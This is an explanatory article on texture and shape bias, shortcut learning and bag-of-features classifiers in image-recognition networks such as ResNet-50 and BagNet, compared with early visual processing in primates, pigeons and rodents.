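# Texture-like shortcuts in artificial vision networks and their resemblance to animal vision

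## What texture, shape and shortcut mean in vision

An image-recognition network is a computer program trained on labelled photographs to assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. It often relies on different visual features from those a person would use. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined two photographs into a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People call it a cat. ResNet-50, a widely used network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9 per cent, followed by the indri (a kind of lemur) and the black swan. Its top answer for the original photograph of the cat was "tabby cat".

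Findings like this one have led researchers to claim that networks recognise texture rather than shape, that they work from small pieces of an image, and that the layout of the pieces makes little difference to their answers. Researchers have made related claims about pigeons, rodents and parts of the monkey brain. These claims are separate, because a system can fit any one of the descriptions without fitting the rest. To see why, it helps to know how a network gets from pixels to a name.

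### From pixels to a class

An image enters a network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small learned filters at every position. A filter is a small table of weights, say three by three. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values under them and adds up the products, so the result is large wherever the image resembles the filter. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) describes the usual sequence, in which filtering produces one "feature map" per filter, the network sets negative values to zero, and a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small block of the map. Each later layer applies its own filters to the maps from the layer before. Training adjusts the filter weights, a little at a time, to raise the score of the correct label.

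A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect that unit, and it grows with depth. A first-layer unit with a three-by-three filter depends on nine pixels. A second-layer unit takes input from a three-by-three block of first-layer units, which together cover five by five pixels, and a third-layer unit covers seven by seven. Pooling speeds up this growth because it shrinks the map, so each later filter spans more of the original image. It also discards some information about position, since the largest value in a block is the same wherever in the block it occurs.

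At the end the network needs one raw score, or logit, for each class. ResNet-50 averages every feature map over all positions and takes a weighted sum:

$$\text{logit}_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\Big(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} F_k(p)\Big)$$

Here $F_k(p)$ is the strength of feature $k$ at position $p$, $P$ is the number of positions, $w_{c,k}$ is the learned weight of that feature for class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

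The average in the middle of that expression matters a good deal for what follows. It comes out the same if one shuffles the positions $p$, so any information about arrangement has to sit inside the features themselves. "Ear above eye" can influence the answer only if some unit has a receptive field large enough to hold both and responds to that particular layout. Some older designs end differently. AlexNet, the eight-layer network whose 2012 result on ImageNet made the method popular, has final layers with separate weights for separate positions, so a rough record of location survives until late. (ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, over a million of them in the usual 1,000-class version, and most of the networks discussed below learned from it.)

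A vision transformer handles space differently from a convolutional network. The design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 of them. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a second, learned list that marks the patch's position. In every layer, each patch can exchange information with every other. Opposite corners of the image can therefore interact in the first layer, whereas in a convolutional network they interact only in deep layers. One extra list gathers the result for classification. Very little about space is built into this design. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the position markers carry no two-dimensional information at the start of training, and that the network has to learn all spatial relations between patches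 from data. Without the markers, shuffling the patches would not change the class scores.

### The visual pathway in primates, birds and rodents

The convolutional design borrows from biology. In the mid-twentieth century, Hubel and Wiesel found two kinds of cell in the primary visual cortex of cats. Simple cells respond to a bar of a certain orientation at a certain place. Complex cells also prefer a certain orientation but tolerate small shifts in position, probably because each collects input from several simple cells. Lindsay traces modern networks back to these findings through Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980, which alternated filtering and pooling layers.

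In primates, signals from the retina pass through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, V1, and then through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, IT, a late stage of the object-recognition pathway. Receptive fields grow along this pathway. *Multi-Scale Spatial Concatenations of Local Features in Natural Scenes and Scene Classification* gives typical sizes of 0.1 to 1 degree of visual angle in V1, 1.4 degrees in V2, 4.8 in V4 and 5.8 to 12 in IT. (A little finger at arm's length covers about one degree.) *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information* gives larger values, 0.5 to 2 degrees in V1 and 10 to 30 in IT, so the exact sizes deserve little weight, but the increase is not in doubt. Preferred features also change, from edge orientation in V1 to crosses and angles in V2, curvature in V4 and complex shapes such as faces in IT.

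Birds do much the same job with different anatomy. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* (Pusch, Clark and colleagues, 2022) matches their two main visual routes to two routes in mammals. The thalamofugal route runs from the retina through the thalamus to the Wulst and corresponds to the primate pathway through V1. The tectofugal route runs through the optic tectum in the midbrain, then a thalamic nucleus, to the entopallium in the forebrain. Pigeons do most of their detailed pattern vision with the tectofugal route, so a pigeon and a monkey looking at the same photograph rely on routes that are not evolutionary counterparts. In both routes, however, receptive fields grow and the preferred features become more complex at each stage, as *Seeing the Forest for the Trees, and the Ground Below My Beak* describes.

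Rodent visual cortex follows the general mammalian plan but is laid out differently. Laramée and Boire (2015), in *Visual cortical areas of the mouse*, count at least nine visual areas around mouse V1, more densely interconnected than those of primates. Neighbouring cells in rodent V1 respond best to unrelated orientations, a salt-and-pepper arrangement, whereas monkeys and cats have orderly orientation columns. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* treats the areas to the side of V1 in rats as the counterpart of the primate object pathway.

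### Texture, shape and bags of features

Texture is image content, such as gravel, fur or brickwork, that one can describe by the statistics of its local features without specifying their exact positions. In the cat-elephant study, Geirhos and colleagues define it as an image region with spatially stationary statistics, meaning that the statistics are the same in every part of the region. A wall of bottles fits this definition, but a single bottle does not, because its neck is at one end and its base at the other.

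Global shape is the outline of an object together with the spatial relations among its parts. Local shapes, such as the hook of a beak or the corner of an eye, fall between texture and global shape because they have a definite contour but fit into a small patch. Researchers classify them differently. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, restrict texture to repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count part-level contours as shape. Under the stationarity definition, however, small contours that repeat across a region are texture. The titles of the 2018 and 2025 papers contradict each other almost word for word, and some of the disagreement is about whether local shapes count as texture or shape.

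A bag of features describes an image by which local features occur in it and how often, ignoring their positions. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) explains the idea by analogy with text. Counting how often each word of a fixed vocabulary appears in a document loses the word order but often still reveals the topic. For images, the "words" are clusters of similar-looking local features, and the classifier receives only their counts. Two pictures with the same counts therefore get the same answer, even if one shows a face and the other shows the parts of a face jumbled together.

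### When a cue is a shortcut

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training images and the usual test images but fails when conditions change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, reach this definition by narrowing down the set of possible decision rules. Most rules do not fit the training images. Some fit them but fail on new images from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. Others pass both tests but fail on images that differ systematically from the training set, and these are shortcuts.

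Their toy example is a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve that task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by location. These rules give the same answers on new images made in the same way. When object and corner were no longer linked, accuracy fell to chance, so the network had learned to go by location.

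The intended rule is, in the 2020 paper's words, "in the eye of the beholder", so whether texture is a shortcut depends on the task. Fur is good evidence of a cat as long as cats have fur and the other classes have different surfaces, which is true of nearly all photographs of cats. It becomes a shortcut when someone changes the fur and still wants the answer "cat". If the task were to sort hides, "elephant" would be the right answer to the composite picture and the cat's outline would be the misleading cue. Texture can be the right cue in practical tasks too. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite and aerial images rely more on texture than networks trained on everyday photographs do, and it is hard to call that a defect when the task is to distinguish forest from farmland.

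### Three properties that come apart

Local reliance means deciding from evidence in small image patches. Insensitivity to arrangement means giving the same answer when the same features are rearranged. Texture bias means choosing the texture's class when an image's texture and shape indicate different classes, and shape bias means choosing the shape's class.

A bag-of-features network that reads only small patches, such as the BagNet of Brendel and Bethge, is built to rely on local features and ignore their arrangement. A small change to the design separates these two properties. The network could still score each patch on its own but weight the score by the patch's position, so that an eye counts towards "cat" near the top of the picture and counts for nothing near the bottom. Shuffling the patches would then change the network's answer, even though it never examines more than one patch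 at a time. The star-and-moon network behaved much like this. Its rule needed only a few white pixels in a particular corner, and it failed when those pixels were moved.

A network can also rely on local information without relying much on texture. Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy a standard ResNet-50 kept. It kept 80 per cent when surface detail was smoothed away, 83 per cent when the image was cut into a three-by-three grid and the tiles were shuffled, and 28 per cent when the grid was six by six. They conclude that the network depends on local shape. The evidence against reliance on texture is weaker than the 80 per cent figure suggests, because by the paper's own measures this type of smoothing leaves about half of the texture signal in place. The network lost little accuracy when the shuffled tiles were 75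 pixels wide but most of it when they were 37 pixels wide, so a claim that a network "ignores arrangement" should specify the scale.

A network can also have a weak texture bias and still be insensitive to how parts are arranged. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square patches, which form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network scores a point only if it names both pictures correctly, and with nine categories, guessing succeeds about once in 81 pairs. Some networks in the study had trained on images whose original textures were replaced with the styles of random paintings. That training makes networks choose shape far more often when shape and texture conflict, but it did little or nothing to raise their anagram scores. Shape bias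 measures the use of shape relative to texture, so it rises when a network uses texture less, even if its grasp of layout has not improved. Across the 86 models in the study, those with a stronger shape bias tended to have higher anagram scores, but the correlation was 0.64, so each measure accounts for only about 41 per cent of the variation in the other.

A system can classify by texture and still perceive shape. A person sorting hides would put the composite picture of a cat with elephant skin among the elephants, but could still see the cat's outline. Texture bias is a preference for texture over shape when the two conflict, and it doesn't show what else the system can perceive.

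### Convergence and levels of likeness

Convergence, in which separately formed systems arrive at similar features or strategies, is one of several explanations for a resemblance. Another is inheritance. Mice and monkeys both have a V1, and according to Laramée and Boire, the accepted reason is that the earliest mammals already had one. Birds are a better candidate for convergence. Pusch and colleagues suggest that the layer-like organisation of the pigeon's visual forebrain may have converged on a solution similar to that of mammals. In artificial networks, a resemblance can also come from copying. Engineers took local filters and pooling from what they knew of V1, so finding these features in a network is not evidence of convergence. Lindsay argues that the matches nobody engineered are what justify using a network as a model of the visual system.

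It also matters what is being compared. Resemblance in behaviour means giving the same answers to the same images, and preferably making the same mistakes, since each image has many possible wrong answers but only one right one. The match can look closer or weaker depending on how finely it is measured. In a large comparison that Lindsay reviews, several convolutional networks resembled humans and monkeys in their overall pattern of object classification but did not predict their responses to individual images.

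Likeness of internal representation means that two systems have similar internal activity when they process images. One method measures how differently a system responds to each pair of images, tabulates these differences for a network layer and for a brain area, and correlates the two tables. Another method predicts a real neuron's firing from a weighted sum of artificial units' activity and checks the prediction on images not used in the fitting. Using the second method, a 2014 study of macaques found that a network's last layer best predicted responses in IT and the layer before it best predicted responses in V4.

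Similarity of mechanism further requires that corresponding parts carry out corresponding operations. Standard convolutional networks clearly fall short here, because their signals run in one direction only. *Beyond core object recognition* notes that the primate visual cortex has abundant recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the same or earlier stages. This difference probably matters less for recognizing objects at a glance, which a single forward sweep seems largely able to support, than for recognizing objects partly hidden behind others.

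Similar behaviour is weak evidence of a similar mechanism, as an anecdote in the shortcut paper illustrates. Rats in a maze appeared to distinguish subtle shades of colour, although their retinas support only crude colour vision. They were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. The story comes from a conversation with a researcher in the early 1990s, which he confirmed by email in 2019, rather than from a published experiment.

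## Why networks and animals develop similar early filters

The best evidence for convergence between image-recognition networks and animals comes from the first stages of processing, where both have filters that respond to spots of light and to edges. Training sets the weights of the network's filters, although engineers choose much of the design around them.

### Spots, edges and one response by hand

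Ganglion cells carry signals out of the retina, and many of them have a receptive field made of a central disc and a surrounding ring. An on-centre cell fires vigorously when light falls on the disc but not on the ring. It fires weakly when the light spreads into the ring, and it stops firing when light covers the whole field evenly. Off-centre cells have the reverse preference. The usual mathematical model is a difference of Gaussians, which subtracts a broad bell-shaped hump from a narrow one. Babaiee, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification*, use a version in which the weight depends only on the distance $r$ from the middle of the field:

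$$D(r)=\frac{A_c}{\gamma^2}\exp\!\Big[-\frac12\Big(\frac{r}{\gamma\sigma}\Big)^2\Big]-A_s\exp\!\Big[-\frac12\Big(\frac{r}{\sigma}\Big)^2\Big]$$

The surround has width $\sigma$ and the centre has width $\gamma\sigma$, where $\gamma$ is less than 1. $A_c$ and $A_s$ set the strengths of the centre and surround humps. When they are equal, the two humps enclose equal volumes, because dividing by $\gamma^2$ makes the centre hump taller by exactly enough to offset its smaller area. Uniform light then gives a response of zero.

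For the simple cells of V1, with their preferred orientations, a common model is the Gabor filter, a striped wave that fades out with distance from its centre:

$$g(x,y)=e^{-\frac{x'^2+\rho^2y'^2}{2\sigma^2}}\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\psi\Big),\qquad x'=x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta,\quad y'=-x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta$$

The angle $\theta$ sets the orientation, $\lambda$ the spacing of the stripes, $\sigma$ the size of the filter and $\rho$ its elongation. The phase $\psi$ shifts the stripes. At $\psi=0$, a positive stripe runs through the middle and the filter responds best to a bright bar. At $\psi=90^\circ$, a positive and a negative stripe meet in the middle and the filter responds best to an edge.

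A three-by-three filter is enough to show the arithmetic. Take a crude centre-surround filter, with a weight of 1 in the middle and −1/8 on each of the eight neighbours, and place it on the bright side of a vertical edge:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac18&-\tfrac18&-\tfrac18\\[2pt]-\tfrac18&1&-\tfrac18\\[2pt]-\tfrac18&-\tfrac18&-\tfrac18\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{applied to}\quad\begin{pmatrix}10&50&50\\10&50&50\\10&50&50\end{pmatrix}$$

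The eight neighbours are three tens and five fifties, so their average is 280/8 = 35, and the response is 50 − 35 = 15. In an evenly lit region it would be zero. One pixel to the left, on the dark side of the edge, the response is 10 − 25 = −15. A network that sets negative values to zero would lose this response. An off-centre filter, which has all signs reversed, gives +15 there, so a system with both kinds of filter responds on both sides of the edge.

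Rotating the patch by 90 degrees leaves the response at 15 because this filter has no preferred orientation. A filter with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right gives 3 × (50 − 10) = 120 for the vertical edge and 0 for the horizontal one. This second filter is a rough version of the edge-type Gabor.

Researchers have found Gabor-like filters in the first layer of convolutional networks since AlexNet. The designers copied biology in using small filters and repeating them at every position, but the weights start as random numbers, and training turns them into striped patterns. Engineers sometimes set the weights too. Babaiee, Hasani and colleagues inserted fixed on-centre and off-centre filters into a network, and accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rose from 40.8 to 44.4 per cent. This is a good argument that such filters are useful, but it is not evidence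 of convergence, because the network did not learn them.

### Sparse coding

Labels might seem to explain the edge filters, since edges help to tell one object from another. But similar filters emerge without any labels, as Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, showed with a method that uses only patches of natural photographs. Sparse coding describes each patch $I$ as a sum of learned features $\phi_i$, each multiplied by an activity $a_i$, and looks for features that allow most activities to be at or near zero. It minimises

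$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\beta\sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, where $S$ can be the absolute value $|a_i|$ and $\beta$ sets how much sparseness matters relative to accuracy.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first finds the activities that minimise $E$ for each patch, keeping the features fixed. It then changes each feature slightly, by an amount proportional to its activity multiplied by the part of the patch that the current sum does not reproduce. The size of the features must also be limited, because otherwise the algorithm could make all activities tiny by making all features huge.

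The penalty term favours a few strong activities over many moderate ones. Suppose one set of features describes a patch with activities (1, 0, 0, 0) and another, equally accurate set needs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The squares add up to 1 in both cases, but the absolute values add up to 1 in the first and 2 in the second, so the first description has a smaller penalty.

This preference matters for natural images because they contain edges. Brightness tends to change little across a surface and then jump at its border. One short, oriented feature can describe a piece of that border, but describing it with waves that cross the entire patch takes many of them, lined up so that they reinforce one another at the edge and cancel elsewhere. The features that can describe a large collection of photographs using only a few at a time are therefore small and oriented, and each responds to a limited range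 of stripe widths. Olshausen and Field list the same three properties for simple cells. Random noise would not produce this result, because if every pixel varies independently with a bell-shaped distribution, one set of perpendicular features is as good as any other.

The filters a method learns also depend on which statistics it uses. Principal components analysis, an older technique, finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of images. It uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, so it doesn't capture the relationships among many pixels that form an edge. Those correlations depend mainly on the distance between two pixels and hardly at all on their position in the patch, so the resulting patterns spread over the whole patch. In a companion paper, Olshausen and Field computed the components of 8-by-8-pixel patches from natural scenes and did not obtain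 a full set resembling simple cells.

Their later paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), focuses on codes with more features than pixels, such as 200 features for a patch of 144 pixels. Many combinations of feature activities can then reproduce the same patch exactly, and the sparsity penalty selects among them.

Sparse coding shows that natural images and a preference for describing each image with few active features are enough to produce these filters. This explains how a network trained to name objects and an animal that has never seen a label could end up with similar filters. It does not establish that V1 learns by sparse coding. In the original algorithm, the change to one feature depends on what all the other features already account for in the image, so updating each synapse would require information about the receptive fields of many other, often distant,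 neurons. Cortex may reach similar filters by another route, or animals may inherit much of the arrangement.

### A small set of filters at every depth

Beyond the first layer, the weights of ordinary convolutional networks look like noise. Each layer has a separate spatial filter for every pair of input and output maps. A depthwise-separable layer instead applies one spatial filter to each input map, then mixes the maps using weighted sums at each position. With 96 input maps, 96 output maps and 7-by-7 filters, this reduces the number of weights from 451,584 to 13,920. Engineers adopted the design to save computation, but it also puts all the spatial processing into a few filters that people can inspect.

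*Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* noted in 2022 that depthwise filters often resemble Gaussian blurs in layers that shrink the image. It suggested an engineering reason, which is that blurring before discarding pixels prevents fine detail from turning into false patterns. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) collected depthwise filters from layers at all depths, over a million for each of two filter sizes. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, to reduce each filter to a single number between 0 and 1. Varying this number across its range produced a continuous series of typical filters, which the researchers divided by eye into about ten patterns. Most were differences of Gaussians and their first and second derivatives, in on-centre and off-centre versions.

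The share of filters that fitted the series was 97 per cent in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a modern convolutional network, about 80 per cent in HorNet and MogaNet, and 57 per cent in ConvMixer. The criterion was fairly loose, since a 7-by-7 filter counted as a match at a cosine dissimilarity of up to 0.3. That limit corresponds to a correlation of 0.7, at which the pattern accounts for only about half of the filter's variation. Some of the patterns have no obvious biological counterpart. Cross-shaped filters become more common with depth in ConvNeXt V2 and make up nearly all the recognisable filters in its last layer, and the researchers say they do not know why.

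The same four researchers later proposed the stronger "master key filters hypothesis", that depthwise filters approach one general set whatever the task, data or architecture. This is part of a wider dispute over universal representations. In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) argue that the set has only eight filters. They started with 50 candidates from the autoencoder and repeatedly dropped the one whose removal least reduced the accuracy of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. Accuracy held up reasonably well until about ten remained. A second search around those ten ended with eight. They then replaced each of the network's 6,624 learned filters with the closest of the eight, rescaled and with a constant added.

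*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters"* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) replaces the eight filters with mathematical formulas from scale-space theory. In this theory, a vision system that has no preferred position or direction, and in which blurring never creates new structure, should use Gaussians and their derivatives as filters. Six of the idealised filters take a horizontal or vertical first derivative, one sharpens the image, and one blurs it. The results below are for ConvNeXt V2 Tiny on ImageNet.

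| Spatial filters | Accuracy when swapped in, no retraining | Accuracy when the network trains around them |
|---|---|---|
| All learned | 83.0% (no swap) | 82.8% |
| Eight master key filters | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Eight idealised filters | 65.7% | 82.5% |
| Eight random filters | 0.1% | not reported |

The swap measures how closely the substitutes match what the network learned. The idealised filters lose 17 points, so the formulas capture much of the learned filters but leave out details that the rest of the network depends on. The right-hand column measures whether eight filters are enough, and they clearly are. That is weaker evidence for convergence than it looks, because the remaining weights can adapt to whatever filters they receive. The missing entry, for eight frozen random filters, would be very useful. If a network trained nearly as well around them, that would suggest that the particular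 shapes matter little.

Training on small datasets provides some evidence that the choice of early filters matters. Babaiee and colleagues report that a small ConvNeXt trained on 2,040 flower photographs reached 66.0 per cent accuracy when it learned its own filters, 73.2 with filters transferred from ImageNet and 77.7 with the eight fixed filters. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the fixed filters did slightly worse than learned ones. One would expect these results if training with enough data produces roughly the same eight filters anyway, although having fewer adjustable weights can also help by itself when data are scarce.

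For the scale-space result, Lindeberg and colleagues initialized the other weights from a pretrained network and used a fully trained one to decide which of the eight filters went where. The networks in the right-hand column of the table therefore began with more information than the eight formulas alone. Two of the three researchers also worked on the master key papers, so the result is not an independent replication.

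The filters resemble V1 less closely than the term "receptive fields" suggests. Of the 6,624 filters, 4,176 were classed as plain blurring filters. The derivative filters line up with the rows and columns of the pixel grid, whereas V1 has cells for every orientation. A network can get other orientations by combining horizontal and vertical derivatives, because the derivative in direction $\varphi$ is $\cos\varphi$ times the horizontal derivative plus $\sin\varphi$ times the vertical one. But the depthwise filters act on different input maps, so this holds only loosely, for the population as a whole.

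### Two likenesses further along

There are fewer clear parallels beyond the first filters, and two cases suggest different conclusions. In the first, Ding and colleagues studied cells in mouse V1 that respond where fine texture changes to coarse texture. Trained networks contain units that do the same.

A single edge filter cannot do this job reliably. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness values 10, 50, 10, 50, 10, 50 on the left and 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 on the right. Both halves average 30, so a filter that compares average brightness gives zero. However, the left half has five jumps of 40 between neighbouring pixels, while the right half has one. A later unit that adds up the sizes of the jumps on the left and subtracts those on the right gives 200 − 40 = 160. This works only if the earlier filters discard the sign of each jump, because otherwise the upward and downward jumps would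 largely cancel.

A unit that responds to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other is plausibly useful to both mice and networks. It could help them detect the border between a furry animal and a blurred background, where the texture often changes from fine to coarse even if brightness and colour hardly differ. In a network, the borrowed design includes the sequence of filtering, removing negative values and filtering again, while training produces the particular combination of fine and coarse.

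The other case is solid shape. A flat grey disc and a shaded ball can have the same outline, and only the gradual change from light to dark shows that the ball is round in depth. Srinath, Connor and colleagues found coding for solid shape both in V4, the area before IT, and in the third layer of AlexNet. AlexNet learned from flat photographs and class names, without depth measurements or three-dimensional models, so its sensitivity to solid shape must come from training, even though its layered design is borrowed.

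Convergence therefore extends beyond texture. Texture is uniform across a region, whereas the shading on a ball changes from bright on one side to dark on the other. This shading is not quite global shape either, since a fragment of a curved surface can fit within one receptive field. Layer 3 of AlexNet contains information about solid shape, but it is unclear how much that information affects the network's answer, because the learned weights in the next five layers can give it a large weight or almost none.

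## How a bag-of-features network classifies an image

A bag-of-features network scores small patches of an image separately and averages the scores, ignoring where the patches lie. The idea predates deep learning, and in the 2000s it was a standard way to classify photographs, using local features that engineers had designed by hand.

### Counting visual words

*Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints* (Csurka, Dance and colleagues, 2004) describes the classic pipeline. A detector picks out distinctive points in the image, such as corners. The system represents the area around each point with a SIFT descriptor, a list of 128 numbers that measure how strongly brightness changes in eight directions within each cell of a four-by-four grid.

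Next, a clustering algorithm groups the descriptors from the training images into the "visual words" of the vocabulary. The system assigns each descriptor in a new image to the word with the nearest cluster centre, counts how often each word occurs, and passes the counts to a classifier.

Csurka and colleagues tried this on 1,776 photographs in seven classes, including faces, trees and bikes, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. One of their classifiers was naive Bayes, which treats every word as independent evidence. In logarithms, its score for class $c$ is

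$$\text{score}_c=\log P(c)+\sum_t N_t\,\log P(v_t\mid c)$$

where $N_t$ is the number of times word $v_t$ occurs in the image, $P(c)$ is how common the class is, and $P(v_t\mid c)$ is how common the word is within the class. Each further occurrence of a word adds the same amount to the score, wherever it lies and whatever else the picture contains. Naive Bayes got 28 per cent of the images wrong. A linear support vector machine, which also takes a weighted sum of the counts but chooses its weights to separate the classes by a wide margin, got 15 per cent wrong. Quadratic and cubic versions can respond to combinations of words, yet they did worse on every class except cars.

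The visual words need not correspond to anything a person would name, such as an eye or a wheel. *Introduction to the Bag of Features Paradigm for Image Classification and Retrieval* (O'Hara and Draper, 2011) reviews an experiment in which a vocabulary made from randomly generated SIFT descriptors raised the error rate by only 5 to 10 percentage points over a vocabulary made from the images themselves.

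Csurka and colleagues expected that unordered patches would not be enough for larger numbers of classes, and that they would have to add geometric information. The spatial pyramid, a later method, adds it by keeping separate counts for each quarter of the image, then for each quarter of those quarters. O'Hara and Draper note that such a system is no longer a true bag of features.

### From ResNet-50 to BagNet

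Brendel and Bethge kept the bag-of-features approach but replaced the hand-designed descriptors with learned ones. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1×1 filters replace most of the 3×3 filters. A 1×1 filter combines the feature maps at a single position, so it cannot widen the receptive field.

*Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of muscle disease that uses BagNet-33 as a component, lists how the network differs from ResNet-50. BagNet-33 starts with a 1×1 filter and a 3×3 filter instead of a 7×7 filter and a pooling step. In each of the four stages that follow, only the first block has a 3×3 filter, so there are five 3×3 filters between the pixels and the final features. The first gives a receptive field 3 pixels wide. Each later one adds twice the current spacing between neighbouring units, and this spacing doubles from one stage to the next,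 so the width grows to 5, 9, 17 and finally 33 pixels. Replacing the last 3×3 filter with a 1×1 filter gives BagNet-17, and replacing the last two gives BagNet-9.

Brendel and Bethge explain alongside their code that a BagNet takes the whole image as input, and that limiting the size of its receptive fields has the same effect as splitting the image into patches. The patches overlap heavily because their centres are only 8 pixels apart. This dense sampling makes BagNets slower than ResNet-50, at about 155 images per second compared with 570.

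For each patch, the network computes 2,048 features, and a linear classifier turns these into one score per class. The logit is the plain average of the patch scores:

$$\text{logit}_c=\frac{1}{P}\sum_p s_c(p),\qquad s_c(p)=b_c+\sum_k w_{c,k}\,F_k(p)$$

This is the last step of ResNet-50 with the sums in a different order. Unlike in ResNet-50, $F_k(p)$ in BagNet depends only on a small square of pixels. BagNet also has no visual words, so it adds up graded evidence instead of counting them as the older systems did.

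An invented example with four patches and two classes shows the arithmetic:

| Patch | Bicycle | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Front wheel | 6 | 1 |
| Rear wheel | 6 | 1 |
| Piece of frame | 2 | 0 |
| Round sign in the background | −2 | 2 |
| **Mean (logit)** | **3** | **1** |

The softmax function gives "bicycle" a probability of $e^3/(e^3+e^1)$, or about 88 per cent. Shuffling the rows doesn't change either mean, so the answer stays the same. If two more wheels replace the frame and the sign, the means become 6 and 1, and the probability of "bicycle" rises to 99 per cent, although the picture contains four loose wheels and no bicycle.

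BagNet's output is exactly invariant only to rearranging the patch scores. Cutting a photograph into tiles and rearranging them can change the output, because some of the overlapping patches will straddle the new joins and contain edges that were not in the original.

The exact size of the patch scores matters little. Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch score in BagNet-33 with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 if it did not. At some thresholds, accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 percentage points of the original. In this version, each class gets one vote from every patch whose score for that class exceeds the threshold, so the network counts patches much as its predecessors counted features.

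### Accuracy and cues on ImageNet

The usual score for these systems is top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that the organisers allowed five guesses because each photograph has only one label, even if it shows both a strawberry and an apple. A network can also confuse similar classes, such as breeds of dog, and still be marked correct if the right label is among its five guesses.

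BagNet-17 reached 80.5 per cent and BagNet-33 reached 87.6 per cent, while older bag-of-features systems had reached up to 75 per cent. A 33-pixel patch covers about 2 per cent of a 224-pixel image. The winners of the ImageNet challenge scored 83.6 per cent in 2012 (AlexNet), 88.3 in 2013 and 93.3 in 2014. The comparison is rough, since the challenge had its own test images and the 2013 winner averaged several networks. Still, BagNet-33 would have been competitive in 2013, so Csurka and colleagues' worry about larger numbers of classes was at least premature. The 2014 winner made roughly half as many errors as BagNet-33, so information that small patches do not supply could still matter a good deal.

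To find out which cues BagNet had learned, Brendel and Bethge looked for the patches that scored highest for each class. For the tench, a large fish, these often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to be photographed holding up their catch. The main cue for book jackets was lettering, so BagNet confused them with T-shirts and websites. Beaks were a cue for flamingos but also for storks. The main cue for grooms was the place where the suit meets the neck.

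Few of these cues are texture in the strict sense. A finger or a beak is a local shape, and in the heatmaps for ten randomly chosen images, most of the evidence lay around the shapes of objects. The heatmap for a deer showed almost no evidence from the forest behind it. Texture did mislead BagNet-33 in one published error, where a green blanket looked like guacamole up close. In another, the network labelled a picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the cucumber slices in it had edges like those of a green apple.

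The method also works with networks trained without labels and with medical images. Chen, Bardes and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Image Patch Embedding Behind the Success of Self-Supervised Learning*, trained networks without labels to give similar descriptions to patches from the same image. They then averaged the descriptions and fitted a linear classifier to the result. With 32-pixel patches, the classifier's first guess was the right ImageNet class 62 per cent of the time. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) averages the scores of 64-pixel patches from chest X-rays 512 pixels wide. On every condition tested except pneumonia, it performed as well as a network that used the full image.

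### Why BagNet's heatmaps are exact

A BagNet heatmap shows the score that each patch gave to one class. The logit is the average of these scores, so the map accounts for all of the evidence. In the bicycle example, each wheel contributed 6/4 = 1.5 to the logit of 3, whatever was in the other patches.

An ordinary convolutional network can produce a map that looks the same. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) point out in *PatchGuard* that one can also apply the final classifier of a network such as ResNet-50 at every position and then average the scores. But each of ResNet-50's final features has a receptive field of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the image, so a high score in the top left corner of the map may depend on something in the bottom right. The map still gives a useful hint of where the evidence is, because a feature depends far more on the centre of its receptive field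 than on the edges.

Xiang and colleagues measured how far such influence can spread in ResNet-50 by adding a small square, designed to mislead the network, that covered 3 per cent of the image. The share of positions whose own top class was wrong rose from 60 to 84 per cent, and the network misclassified 99.9 per cent of the images. In BagNet-17, a square of that size away from the border would overlap only about 7 per cent of the possible patches. Ordinary photographs contain nothing so disruptive, so the experiment gives little evidence of how far influence usually spreads in ResNet-50.

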